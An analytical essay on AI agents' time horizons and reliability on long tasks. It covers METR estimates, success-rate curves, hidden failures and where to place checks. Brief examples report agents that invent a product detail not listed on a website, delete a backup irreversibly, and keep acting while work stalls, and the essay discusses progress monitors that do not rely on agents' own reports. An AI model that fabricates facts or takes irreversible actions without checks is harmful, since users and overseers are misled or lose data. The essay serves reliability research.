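METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the older task set had few long tasks. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could more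 than double or halve the horizons.

The same proportional increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is further evidence against a constant failure rate per minute.

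METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so success on them may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-style estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The size of this gap is uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on other tests.

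METR found a similar weakness in tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How errors can add up while horizons grow

An agent's horizon can grow even if its errors still add up, because the horizon depends on how often the agent makes an error that it never corrects. In the half-life model, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, compared with 2.5% for an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

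Ord noted that *k* had hardly changed as models improved, while the failure rate had dropped throughout the task. This would happen if models made fewer mistakes at every stage or corrected more of them.

Agents have more opportunities to correct mistakes than a model reasoning without tools. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The agent can run the program after every change, so a wrong change often wastes a few minutes instead of ruining the whole task. A model writing a long proof without tools has no outside check, which may be one reason models of early 2026 failed on ProloNg's long proofs while agents were completing software tasks that take humans hours.

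Agents can also complete longer tasks without taking more steps. METR notes that agents often write code all at once where a human would make many small changes. An agent that needs 50 actions for a day of human work has fewer chances to lose track than one that needs 500.

Horizon data alone can't show how much each of these factors contributed. Researchers could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without access to test results. If the horizon were much shorter without those results, much of the recent progress would depend on outside checks, and we should expect less progress in work where mistakes produce no error message.

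### Median success and reliable success

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do unattended, since most employers would not accept a worker who fails half the time. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the table shows the horizons at higher success rates under three curves. The last column uses the type of curve that METR fits, with the 80% horizon set to a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

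| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |

These figures are calculated, not measured. They agree fairly well at 80% but differ by a factor of about 16 at 99%, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them, most of them very short.

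The averages also hide differences between tasks. If GPT-5 is typical, an agent may be highly reliable on some two-hour tasks and useless on others. A company that wants to automate a particular job would learn more by running an agent on it 20 times than by looking up the agent's horizon. The company would also benefit from checking the worst run, because an average can hide an occasional disaster, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Vending-Bench.

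### Failures that nobody notices

Many of the failures described above would not attract attention the way a crash or running out of money does. The agent at Funnel received only successful replies while it repeated its query. In one HORIZON example, an agent uses an outdated description of a database and gets wrong results without any error message. In another, an agent has to find a product detail that the website doesn't list, so it invents a plausible one.

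One early error in a long task can affect many later steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) emphasizes such cases in its analysis of 2,518 runs on software, command-line and science tasks. If an agent reads the wrong column in a sales table on Monday, every chart it makes that week may be wrong, even though each one follows correctly from the data it used.

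Software that checks only for errors will miss these cases. A better monitor measures the work's progress without relying on the agent's own reports. In Vending-Bench, a daily count of items sold would have shown that the business had stalled, even while the agent was sending emails. For a programming agent, the equivalent might be the number of tests that pass.

### Where to put checks

Checks are most valuable before irreversible actions. In HORIZON's example of the deleted backup, comparing the copied data with the original before the deletion would have prevented the loss, instead of only revealing it afterwards.

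Checks are also useful where later work depends on an earlier result. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Qwen3-8B made many more errors in the second half of a 48-step chain. When the researchers gave it the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task. Part of the benefit may have come from shorter lists and from removing the earlier reasoning, but the restart also depended on having a result known to be correct.

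Dividing a long job into parts and checking each one could make an agent more likely to complete it. Suppose a job takes a human 24 hours and the agent fails at a constant rate, with a half-life of 27 hours. Without checks, it completes the job 54% of the time. Dividing the job into eight equal parts, checking each one and letting the agent retry a failed part once raises the success rate to 96%. If the checks catch only half of the failures, the success rate is 72%.

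Kim and colleagues tested a way to check an agent's work that doesn't require a known solution. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had also viewed while working on the same bug, the software sent it a message that the file was relevant. The share of bugs GPT-5 fixed rose from 66% to 69%, which could be due to chance. About half of the messages pointed to files that were not part of the reference fix.

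The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If an agent fails the same part twice in the same way, a third attempt will probably fail too, so the software should pass the work to a person.
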